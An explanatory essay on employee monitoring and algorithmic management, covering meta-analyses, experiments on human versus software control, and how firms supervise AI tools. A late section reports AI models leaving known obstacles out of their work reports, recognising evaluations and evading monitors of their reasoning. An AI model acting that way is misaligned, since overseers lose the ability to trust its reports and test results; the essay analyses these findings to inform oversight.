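These correlations are small. If half the people in a study are monitored and half are not, a correlation of 0.1 means that the two groups differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The correlations with performance could easily be zero. In an early version of their analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring correlated with slightly better performance of core tasks, at 0.11. In the published version of 2022, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 people, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. They still found more stress among monitored people, and better attitudes where organisations monitored openly and less invasively.

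How an employer uses monitoring seems to matter. Ravid and colleagues found that attitudes were worst when employees had no explanation for it, with a correlation of −0.27, but this is based on only three samples and the true figure could be zero. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was associated with a larger fall in job satisfaction when it came with performance targets (−0.25) than when it didn't (−0.08). Feedback was also associated with lower satisfaction and more stress. Employees may partly dislike the pressure that managers apply with the data.

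Few of the studies measured trust. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, found nine that did. Five reported that monitoring lowered trust, three that it raised trust, and one that it had no effect. The effects tended to be better where employers announced the monitoring fully and supervisors were supportive. This count gives a small, poor study as much weight as a large, good one, so it shows only that monitoring can raise or lower trust.

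The weak averages for performance are compatible with the gains in restaurants and minibuses, partly because Siegel and colleagues had only three field experiments. Most of their other field studies compared employees who were already monitored with employees who weren't, and employers don't choose whom to monitor at random. Suppose a firm's trusted employees produce 100 units each and its other employees produce 80. The firm monitors only the others, and their output rises to 90 each. A researcher comparing the two groups will find that monitored employees produce 10 units less, even though monitoring raised their output by 10. The same problem could explain why monitoring goes with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, since a firm with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras.

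The studies also measure different things. Nairobi's drivers brought in about the same revenue with and without monitoring, so a study that measured performance by revenue would have found no benefit. The owners gained because their vehicles broke down less. Siegel and colleagues' evidence on counterproductive behaviour, which includes browsing the web at work, comes from employees' reports about themselves or their coworkers, while Pierce and colleagues had the restaurants' sales records.

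Monitoring can do the most good where people have both the opportunity and a reason to cheat. One of the laboratory studies that Siegel and colleagues discuss asked undergraduates to put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Unlike workers who collect fares or sell drinks, the students had no money to steal, so monitoring could prevent little but could still make them nervous.

The relationship between monitoring and performance can also vary widely between workplaces even when the average is near zero. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies. If these correlations follow a normal distribution, about 95% lie between −0.21 and 0.19. The upper end corresponds to a performance gain of nearly two-fifths of a standard deviation, and the lower end to a somewhat larger loss.

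Siegel and colleagues also left out studies of handwashing in hospitals, because it is a single, well-defined behaviour and most work is more varied. This was reasonable for an average meant to describe whole jobs, but it removed some of the tasks where monitoring is most likely to help. A sensor can detect whether a nurse used the soap dispenser much more easily than it can detect whether she was kind to the patient.

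## How do workers respond to monitoring and decisions by algorithms?

The minibus owners in Nairobi used software to track where each vehicle went, but they still judged for themselves whether a driver had done his job. Under algorithmic management, software also makes some of these assessments. However, the OECD policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* uses the term broadly enough to include a tool that only collects data on workers.

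### From a phone call to a warning

Suppose a call centre uses software to supervise its staff. The software first collects data, such as how long each call lasts. Such systems gather data, often in real time, on workers, their workspace, their tasks and the digital tools they use, according to *Worker participation and representation* (2025), a study from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. The software could also record whether staff are polite. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes a Burger King chatbot, built into headsets, that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you.

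The software then turns the data into a score. One worker takes 50 calls in a day. Forty-eight last six minutes each, and two, from recently bereaved customers, last 56 minutes each, so her average is eight minutes. If everyone starts with 100 points and loses 10 for each minute their average is above a six-minute target, she scores 80.

The software then recommends a warning for anyone who scores below 85. The worker's supervisor decides whether to issue it, and may listen to the calls first or just accept the recommendation. In a fully automated system, the software would issue the warning without the supervisor. Finally, the worker can appeal and explain the two long calls, if she knows how the software calculated her score and somebody has the authority to change it.

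If the software had used the median call length, which a few unusual calls hardly affect, she would have scored 100. The person who chose the average therefore largely decided her case, probably without thinking about bereaved customers. The reason for the long calls is in the recordings, so a supervisor who looks only at the score won't learn it.

### How common is it?

In October 2026, the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a poll of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the companies already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. The 42% figure overstates how many use it to manage staff, because the most common use was customer service. Of the companies using these tools, 36% monitored performance and productivity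 with them, or about 15% of all companies surveyed. Most of the companies using the tools described their use as limited and experimental, and companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated.

An OECD study published in 2025 found much higher rates in a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% of managers worked at firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey asked about 15 uses, and a firm counted if it had any one of them, even just software that allocates shifts or tracks working time. Tools that evaluate workers were much less common in the European countries, at 35%.

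American firms also use far more of these tools. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. The gap is widest for sanctioning workers. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that 67% of American firms in the OECD survey use software for this, compared with 4% in Europe.

Workers report less algorithmic management than their employers do. A survey of over 70,000 workers across the EU, described in Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, found that algorithmic management affected about a quarter of them, while 37% said that their employer tracked their hours. Worker and employer surveys can both be right, because a firm that schedules one warehouse by software counts as a user even if most of its staff work elsewhere. Some workers may also be unaware of the software. Algorithmic management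 is far more common in online platform work, where people find and do jobs through a website. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports a survey in which three-quarters of such workers in Europe experienced constant time tracking and half experienced surveillance of their screens.

Managers like these tools more for themselves than for their staff. In the OECD survey, 60% said the tools improved the quality of their own decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. But nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. In addition, 27% worried that the software did not adequately protect workers' health, and the same share said they could not follow its logic. A supervisor who can't follow it would struggle to tell the call-centre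 worker why she got 80. In the Eurobarometer, 49% of companies said they did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

### Would you rather have a human boss?

Experiments on the hidden costs of control give some reason to expect that workers will mind monitoring by software less than monitoring by a manager. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, agents gave less when the principal chose to impose a minimum, but this effect disappeared when the minimum was not the principal's choice. If control does harm because it reveals a low opinion of the agent, software should do less harm because it has no opinion of him. Software may also seem more even-handed than a manager who favours her friends. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) similarly predicted that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that no human is watching.

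Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, predicted the opposite. They cite research showing that people think algorithms can't take context or individual circumstances into account, and that people overestimate how well other humans can read their intentions. So the call-centre worker may expect a supervisor to understand why she stayed on the line, but expect software only to count the minutes. If software monitors her, she may feel she has to behave in whatever way is hardest to misinterpret. A student whose exams were monitored by software described trying to "become like a mannequin".

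Both predictions are about what workers believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. A human supervisor may never listen to the call, and the software's settings may reflect her favouritism.

### Experiments on human and algorithmic control

Schlund and Zitek first asked 107 people to recall one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomous under AI and having a stronger desire to resist it. However, they were probably comparing quite different situations, such as an automated exam and a conversation with a boss.

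In the second experiment, groups of students met on Zoom to think of themes for an amusement park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them, and told the others that an AI would. After three minutes, each group received a message saying that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes, thinking of attractions for their park. The "AI Technology Feed" in the meeting was a Zoom account that the researchers had created, so the experiment tested how students reacted to believing that an AI was judging them.

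This first version was flawed because the assistant spoke to the students and then left, while the AI feed sent a written message and stayed throughout the meeting. Schlund and Zitek therefore ran a third experiment in which both judges appeared only as a name on the screen, stayed throughout and sent written messages. The table gives the averages for the first three experiments.

| Experiment | Measure | Monitored by AI | Monitored by a person |
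|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled experiences, 107 people | Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| | Wish to resist (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| Amusement park, 157 students | Ideas per student | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| | Students who criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Amusement park with matched conditions, 117 students | Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| | Ideas per student | 6.18 | 7.74 |
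| | Students who criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |

Students who thought an AI was monitoring them had 27% fewer ideas in the first version of the experiment and 20% fewer in the second. Schlund and Zitek expected the loss of autonomy to explain the drop. It seemed to explain the extra criticism, but students who felt less autonomous did not have noticeably fewer ideas. The researchers suggest instead that the students may have found the AI cold or distracting.

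The study also had no unmonitored group, so we can't tell whether the AI made students less productive or the human made them more productive. An employer who replaced a supervisor with software would lose output either way, but one who currently monitors nobody needs to know which explanation is right.

*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) comes closer to an answer because it compares work with and without control. The 244 agents each had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to the exact middle. An agent and his principal each earned 12 points, or 6 cents, for every correct slider. Under control, the agent earned nothing unless he reached a minimum, which was 4, 13 or 26 sliders depending on the version. In some pairs the principal decided whether to impose the minimum. In the others an algorithm decided for her, effectively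 by tossing a coin, although the participants didn't know how it chose.

Control raised performance when the principal imposed it but had no such effect when the algorithm did. Following Falk and Kosfeld, the researchers had predicted that control would lower performance in both cases. Higher minimums did not lower performance. Each pair then played an investment game in which the agent decided how much to send. Agents whom the principal had controlled were less likely to send anything. Agents also seemed to view control more negatively when it came from a person, though this result was exploratory.

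Agents resented human control more than algorithmic control but worked harder under it, so this experiment supports Raveendhran and Fast's prediction about feelings and Schlund and Zitek's results about performance. However, the algorithm imposed the minimum at random, while the principals chose when to impose it. In the later rounds, the principals may have been reacting to what their agents had already done, which would distort the comparison.

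*The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) also compared human and automated control. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's summary, employees chose significantly higher effort when a human manager set the threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did. The employees only stated how much costly effort they would make and did no work. Still, all three studies found that people put in more effort when a human was in charge.

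One likely reason is that software can't express trust or distrust. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite an experiment by Burdin and colleagues in which workers put in more effort when their principal chose not to control them than when a neutral third party made the same choice. A manager who tells an employee that she won't read his expense claims may earn some goodwill, but if software just doesn't select his claims for checking, there is nobody for him to feel grateful to.

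Findings differ more on which kind of control people resent, perhaps because the tasks differed. Software can check whether a slider is in the middle without judging quality. Ideas for an amusement park vary in quality, so assessing them only by number could easily be unfair. One student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate", although the human assistant delivered the same scripted criticism. If this explanation is right, workers should accept software that counts parcels more readily than software that rates how they comfort a customer. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving both kinds of task to the same people.

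The principals in Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's study had no say in whether the algorithm imposed the minimum. In a real firm, the employer chooses the software, sets the target and decides what happens to people who miss it. Workers can therefore blame a person for what the software does, and may see the employer's choices as a sign of distrust.

### What the monitoring is for

Schlund and Zitek's last experiment varied the purpose of the monitoring. They asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while either a person or an algorithm analysed a sample of their calls. Some imagined that the analysis would evaluate their performance, and others that it would only give them feedback to help them improve. People then rated how likely they would be to look for another job, from 1 to 7.

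| Purpose | Intention to quit, algorithm | Intention to quit, person |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Feedback only | 4.34 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether a person or an algorithm did it. Using the algorithm only for feedback, rather than for evaluation, lowered the average intention to quit by 0.86 points. Intention to quit differed by at most 0.28 points between person and algorithm, which was not statistically significant for either purpose. People expected to feel significantly less autonomous under the algorithm when the purpose was evaluation, but not when it was only feedback.

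The result makes sense, although it is easy to say that one would quit an imaginary job. A mistake in private feedback does the worker little harm, because she knows about the bereaved customers and can ignore the software's advice to be quicker. If the same score determines her pay, she has to persuade somebody else to ignore it. Schlund and Zitek warn that calling the monitoring developmental and then using it to evaluate people could cause an extensive backlash.

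Studies of people who already work under algorithms also suggest that context matters. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that workers comply or resist depending partly on whether the surveillance strips their behaviour of its context. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do small jobs online, in three waves. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite a survey of platform workers by Chen and Chen in which algorithmic management reduced trust because workers felt that the platform didn't care about them, but also increased it because they liked the flexibility and having fewer managers interfere.

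Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT, and they point out that reactions could change with the technology. Language models can now summarise a whole conversation and estimate how the speakers felt, so a newer system might well detect that a customer was grieving. Workers may worry less that software will misjudge them and more about how much it can infer about them.

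### Do algorithms make jobs more stressful?

*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, uses a large 2024 survey of European workers. It compares people who say computer programs monitor their performance, allocate their tasks or schedule their work with people who don't. Those under algorithmic management reported higher demands of almost every kind, especially more work, time pressure and emotional strain. They also generally reported higher job strain.

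Job strain was most strongly associated with automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and least strongly with automated task allocation. Eurofound also found that people with both algorithmic monitoring and job strain were more likely to report exhaustion and work-family conflict. The association for the two combined was larger than one would expect from either alone.

These are correlations, and employers may install such software in jobs that were already stressful. Suppose that there are 100 warehouse workers and 100 office workers, and that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second have a stressful job whether or not software manages them. Software manages 60 of the warehouse workers and 20 of the office workers. Among the 80 people under algorithmic management,

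(60 × 40% + 20 × 10%) / 80 = 32.5%

have a stressful job. Among the other 120 the figure is 20%. Algorithmic management goes with much more stress in this example, although it causes none.

Comparing people in the same occupation would remove this problem, but a firm with a harsh manager might still be more likely both to buy the software and to exhaust its staff. Respondents also described their stress and their software in the same interview, and an exhausted worker may pay more attention to being monitored. The survey can therefore show which workers are most likely to need help, but not how much switching off the software would reduce their strain.

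Scheduling software is associated with more strain than task allocation software. Unpredictable shifts are a plausible reason, since they could cause both strain and trouble at home. If algorithmic management were only a marker of a stressful workplace, there would be no obvious reason for this difference between types of software.

The results also differ by country. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, studied digital monitoring and algorithmic management in ordinary jobs across the EU. They found that some forms were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, almost exclusively in central and eastern member states. In western countries, job quality was generally no worse. They conclude that labour market institutions are key to preventing harm. That is plausible, but eastern and western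 Europe also differ in their industries and in how easily workers can find a better job.

### Asking workers first

A more direct way to study these institutions is to let workers influence the software and see what changes. The OECD's *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* did this in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, which researchers could alter to change both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, which represents employees in German firms, then discussed how to design the system.

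They agreed on a design that they believed would make the jobs better while preserving the firm's productivity gains. This is encouraging, because managers might have expected every improvement in job quality to reduce output. In the call centre, for example, exempting calls with bereaved customers from the time target might prevent many unfair warnings while barely reducing output.

This result comes from a simulation, and the OECD's own summary describes what participants judged the design would do. Supporters of consultation sometimes overstate the result. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) write that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Productivity could turn out differently after a year of real work, and the researchers who ran the simulation call for studies with more people,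 industries and countries.

TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms in the employer survey claimed to consult workers, but that they mainly consulted managers. Works councils don't always help either. In two German cases described by the research project INCODING, an industrial company and a delivery service, the works council lacked the ability to analyse the technology and shape how the firm used it.

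### Surveillance that nobody planned

At the delivery service in the INCODING study, an app matches orders to drivers. The works council says managers informally use the app's data to discipline drivers, which management firmly denies. The app needs drivers' locations to assign orders, so the same records would exist whichever side is right.

Monitoring can begin as a side effect, without anyone deciding to monitor, as it did in the organisation that Hurmelinna-Laukkanen and colleagues studied. If control hurts because it signals distrust, monitoring that nobody chose should do no harm until managers know that the data exist and must choose whether to use them. Employees can't easily tell whether managers have chosen to leave the data alone, and may start to look for signs that they haven't.

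In a current lawsuit, twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity using keystrokes, screen content, messages and emails, and then used the scores to choose whom to dismiss in its 2026 layoffs. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that a federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. The judge's refusal doesn't settle whether Meta produced such scores or how much they influenced the dismissals.

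Allegations like these are hard for employees to prove and for an employer to dispel. Employees may know that software records their typing, but they can't see the score or recommendation. An employer can truthfully say that a person approved every dismissal, even if a score determined whose names that person saw.

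## What changes when the one supervised is an algorithm?

A firm that buys software to approve expense claims or rank job applicants has to decide how closely to check it. Most of the evidence on checking is about people, who may resent it, behave better because of it, or behave well only while they are being checked. Software differs on each of these points, so a firm can't simply supervise it like a new employee.

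### Software doesn't take offence

In Falk and Kosfeld's game, agents gave less because a principal had chosen to restrict them. The explanations for this all depend on something the agent believes or feels, such as that the principal distrusts him or that he has lost some freedom. Nobody has established that software has a counterpart to any of these. If a finance team starts rereading every claim that the expense software approves, the software keeps approving claims as before. The indirect effect of control, which works through the agent's trust in the principal, disappears, leaving only the direct effect of the check.

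Checks on an algorithm may still cause resentment among the staff who work with it. Suppose a recruiter reviews a hiring tool's shortlists, and the firm asks a colleague to recheck every list she approves. She may react much like an employee whose manager starts reading his expense claims. If she also chose the tool and spent months adjusting it, even a check on the software may feel like a check on her judgement. The firm could tell her it is only testing the tool, but she would have good reason to object if the results then appeared in her appraisal.

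### A check corrects errors but doesn't deter them

Suppose an employee pads 20% of his claims when nobody reads them, but only 5% when his manager reads one in ten. Over 1,000 claims, reading 100 cuts padded claims from 200 to 50. Software that wrongly approves 20% of claims does so whether or not anyone checks. If the manager reads 100 of its 1,000 decisions and spots every error in them, she finds about 20 and misses about 180 in the rest.

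She gains much more if she finds out why the errors occur. Perhaps the software reads American dates the wrong way round, and one correction would remove all 200 errors. Much of the value of checking software therefore comes from fixing the problems found, and a firm that can't change the software or persuade the vendor to change it loses most of that value.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the economic theory of delegation only partly applies to AI. They keep its language of authorised actions and reporting, but drop the assumption that the agent has rival interests that the principal must align through incentives. Instead, they argue, an AI system may have dispositions that differ from what the principal asked for or that drift over time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that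 most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that designers can give them an incomplete objective or one with loopholes.

For example, developers might train a hiring tool to predict which applicants past managers invited to interview. If those managers favoured people from their own universities, the tool will probably favour them too. The threat of an audit can't make the tool fairer, but an audit may show the developers that they need a different objective.

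Shared values are also harder to rely on. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding, and that employees learn much of what an organisation cares about through training and experience. An AI agent has no such background, and a conversation may not change its dispositions. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approved each message, she would lose the time she hoped to save, so they propose that she first set out rules, values and conditions for referring a message to her, then revise them after inspecting the logs.

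Checks can still deter people who use or supply the software. Employees may pad fewer claims if they know that someone rereads what the software approves, and a vendor may test an update more carefully if its customers test it too.

### A track record builds faster and expires sooner

A manager may need months to find out how honest an employee is, but a firm can run expense software on 1,000 old claims overnight and compare its decisions with those of careful reviewers. If the claims are a random sample and the software gets all 1,000 right, the firm can be about 95% confident that the software's error rate on such claims is below 0.3%, because software with that error rate would get them all right only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). The firm can also rerun a claim with one detail changed, such as the employee's name, whereas a human reviewer would remember the first version.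 Software built on a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the firm may have to run each case several times.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations continuously adjust an AI's authority as they learn about the system, instead of fixing that authority in advance. The trusting player in Perret and colleagues' game similarly checks less after enough good rounds. But that player has the same partner throughout the game, while a vendor can replace its software overnight.

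Suppose the old version made errors in 0.1% of claims. The firm thinks there is a 90% chance that the new version is equally good and a 10% chance that it makes errors in 5% of claims. Its expected error rate is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

or about six times the old rate. The firm should therefore check more after an update, even if the new version is probably fine.

OpenAI updated its models in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A customer who had stopped checking GPT-6 Astra's reports because they had been complete would have had more reason to check the new models' reports.

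A track record is also weak evidence of how an algorithm will handle new kinds of cases. A hiring tool that has ranked sales staff well for years may rank nurses badly, and it may not flag that the job is unfamiliar.

Finally, the same fault can affect every copy of a program. Suppose 50 offices each handle 20 claims in foreign currency a month, and each office's manager has a 2% chance of misunderstanding the currency rule and wrongly rejecting all 20. On average, one office makes the mistake and rejects 20 valid claims. If one program with the same 2% chance of a fault handles every office's claims, the expected number of wrongful rejections is also 20, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 1,000. Faults may also be harder to notice, because an employee in Leeds can't point out that Bristol paid an identical claim.

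### Does it behave the same way outside a test?

A manager learns little from good behaviour under announced checks, because a dishonest employee would behave well too. Ordinary software does not have this problem. A program that adds up receipts processes a test claim exactly as it processes a real one, so every test works like an unannounced check.

Some recent language models show signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the technical report on its November models, describes more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Mowshowitz also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

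Earlier models from two laboratories had shown similar signs. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by Apollo Research, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than it would in ordinary use. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that Apollo found no serious misalignment but didn't regard its tests as strong evidence, because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

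None of this shows that these models behave worse when nobody is testing them. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about oversight or grading that lies outside the task "metagaming", and writes that it does not in itself cause harm. But it warns that this reasoning may stop appearing in what the model writes, so a tester who finds no mention of a test can't conclude that the model didn't recognise that it was being tested.

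Evaluation awareness makes a good result weaker evidence, since a model that recognises a test might pass it and still misbehave elsewhere. It gives no similar reason to dismiss a bad result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. A firm that uses such a model can supplement tests by checking a sample of the model's real decisions. A hiring tool that only applies a fixed formula to applicants' qualifications cannot recognise a test, but a buyer may not know whether a tool works this way or includes a language model.

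### Who decides when software draws up the shortlist?

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. A hiring tool shortlists five, and the hiring manager interviews them and chooses one. The firm's rules let her hire any of the 200. But at six minutes per application, reading the 195 that the tool left out would take her 19.5 hours, so she reads only the five.

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to implement one's preferred choice, from real authority, the capacity to do so in practice (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). The manager has formal authority over the whole appointment but real authority over only the last five candidates. If the best applicant reaches the shortlist 70% of the time, she will hire that person at most 70% of the time, however good her judgement is.

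Most of the tool's share of real authority belongs to whoever decided what it should look for, just as it belonged to the person who chose the average call length in the call-centre example.

Aghion and Tirole also showed that supervision can discourage an agent from learning. If a manager reads all the applications herself and often overrules her recruiter, he has less reason to study them. She might therefore do better by staying uninformed, because he then knows that she won't interfere. A fixed program doesn't become less thorough because a manager may overrule it, so checking doesn't have this drawback when the recruiter is software. But an algorithm that often overrules a person can discourage that person from learning.

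### Why a better algorithm can make people less careful

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to study whether an organisation should give the final decision to a person or an AI. In one example, a firm and its hiring manager may prefer different candidates. The firm's ideal candidate is worth B to the firm and βb to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth αB to the firm and b to her. α and β are at most 1 and measure how well the two sides' preferences agree.

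At first, the manager doesn't know which candidate is which. She finds out with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. The AI identifies the firm's ideal candidate with probability E and otherwise recommends nobody. If both the manager and the AI fail, nobody gets the job, because a random choice would be too risky.

If the manager has authority, she hires her favourite when her research succeeds and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. The firm's expected payoff is

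eαB + (1 − e)EB.

If the AI has authority, its recommendation prevails whenever it has one, and the manager's favourite gets the job only when it doesn't. The firm then expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The AI's ability also affects how hard the manager works. Athey and colleagues' simplest version sets b at 1 and can be read as subtracting e²/2 from her payoff for effort e. When she has authority, she gains 1 if she finds her favourite, compared with the βE she can expect from the AI, so she chooses e = 1 − βE. When the AI has authority, her research matters only if the AI finds nobody, so she chooses e = 1 − E. Her effort falls as the AI improves in both cases, and is never higher when the AI has authority. Athey and colleagues describe this as falling "asleep at the wheel".

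The table applies these formulas to a firm for which B is 100, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5.

| Chance that the AI finds the ideal candidate | Manager's chance of success if she decides | Firm's payoff if she decides | Manager's chance of success if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 90 | – | – |
| 50% | 75% | 80 | 50% | 72.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 86 | 20% | 83.6 |
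| 95% | 52.5% | 92.4 | 5% | 95.2 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves this firm 10 points worse off than having no AI, even though the manager can overrule it. The firm is still worse off with an AI that succeeds 80% of the time. If the AI succeeds 95% of the time, the firm should let it decide.

These losses occur because the manager was extremely diligent before the AI arrived. If her effort costs e² instead of e²/2, she succeeds only half the time without an AI, and the firm's payoff is 45. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time raises that payoff to 83 if she keeps the final decision. A mediocre hiring tool is therefore most dangerous to a firm whose managers already choose well and would make less effort once they had it.

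Athey and colleagues derive four kinds of AI that a firm might want.

| Who has authority | A better AI is worth having | A worse AI can be more profitable |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Replacement AI, which is good enough to take over the decision | Unreliable AI, which the firm keeps below its possible performance so that people still do research |
| Person | Augmentation AI, which helps people without reducing their effort much | Antagonistic AI, which makes recommendations that people dislike enough to do their own research |

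The idea of an antagonistic AI follows from the mathematics, but a firm would be unwise to use one for hiring because its bad recommendations could hurt applicants, whose interests the mathematical model leaves out.

The model also makes supervision simpler than it usually is. In the basic version, the AI either gives the right answer or gives no answer. A real hiring tool may rank all 200 applicants even when it has no good basis for the ranking, and the manager has to work out when to ignore it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) addresses this problem and treats the effort people put into verification as the factor that determines whether AI adds to human expertise or leaves it unused.

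A firm could also reward effort directly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who accepts the AI's recommendation unless she expects to gain more from solving the problem herself than the effort costs her. If using her own judgement would be worth £5 more to her on average but cost her £8 in effort, she defers, even when the organisation would gain £50 from a better decision. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions, which here would have to exceed £3. Such a bonus could also pay people to ignore good advice, so the firm would need to know where their judgement improves decisions.

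Clearer explanations from the AI might not help either. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) describes a case in which an AI that people can't interpret leads to more accurate decisions, because it gives the decision-maker a reason to seek more information at her own cost. This is only one example, and an explanation can also reveal a mistake. But Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs, and most versions of the model support her.

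### The people behind the software

In the basic model, the AI recommends the candidate who is best for the firm. Somebody has to define "best", and when the firm buys its software, that is often the vendor. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation", in which the organisation delegates judgement to an AI system and the vendor limits what that system will recommend. The organisation can change its instructions to the system but not the vendor's training.

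Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and with tasks in which models ranked the interests of different groups. Park compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards goals such as honesty and avoiding harm. The trained model was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason. The training also changed which groups' interests the model favoured. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid.

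Park also calculates how far a model's behaviour must move before it changes its usual recommendation. If it recommends one option with probability p under neutral wording, the minimum distance is

½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

This is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99% and 2.76 when p is 99.9%. So a buyer who sees the same recommendation in nearly every trial should not assume that better instructions can reverse it.

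Rigidity can be useful, since most firms don't want a hiring tool that agrees to discriminate when a manager describes a crisis. The evidence on commercial models is also indirect, because Park could not compare them before and after alignment training. But a firm is responsible for decisions based on values it did not choose and may not be able to inspect.

The vendor has commercial interests too. A customer can see how many hours a hiring tool saves, but it seldom learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. The vendor therefore has more reason to make the tool fast than to make it fair to those applicants. The vendor's developers may work towards whatever score it uses to judge them, and the customer's purchasing manager may be slow to report that a tool they recommended doesn't work. These are inferences from agency theory, which was designed for such conflicts of interest,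 and not findings about particular vendors.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models an AI adviser that has no stake in its user's final choice, and so no incentive to persuade her. A human recruiter, by contrast, might push for a friend. But a jobs website that earns a fee for each appointment can adjust its software to favour applicants who are likely to accept quickly. The hiring firm can then receive biased advice even though the software has no motive of its own.

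A firm can influence the vendor through deterrence, reputation and contracts, even though it can't deter the software. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that proof of where an AI's output came from, together with a clear assignment of liability, will become an important source of market power. If vendors were liable, they would have a reason to care about wrongly rejected applicants, provided somebody could detect the errors.

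### Can anyone trust software, or only rely on it?

We rely on an alarm clock to ring, but few people would say it betrayed them when the battery ran out. Mayer and colleagues held that a farmer takes a risk on the weather without trusting it, and they would presumably say the same of someone who relies on a simple expense program. The program clearly has ability, one of their three components of trustworthiness, but the other two, benevolence and integrity, seem to require motives and principles.

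The best argument for keeping the word "trust" for people is that only people can be held responsible. A colleague who promises to check a hotel bill and doesn't bother has wronged the manager, whereas software that misses the same bill has malfunctioned, and only the people who built, sold or chose it can owe her an explanation. A firm that talks about trusting the algorithm may forget to consider whether those people are trustworthy.

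Perret and colleagues make the best opposing argument. They point out that nobody can reliably observe the internal states of a language model or a person, so a definition of trust that depends on those states is hard to apply to either. They define trust as reduced monitoring, and applying that definition requires only a record of who checks what.

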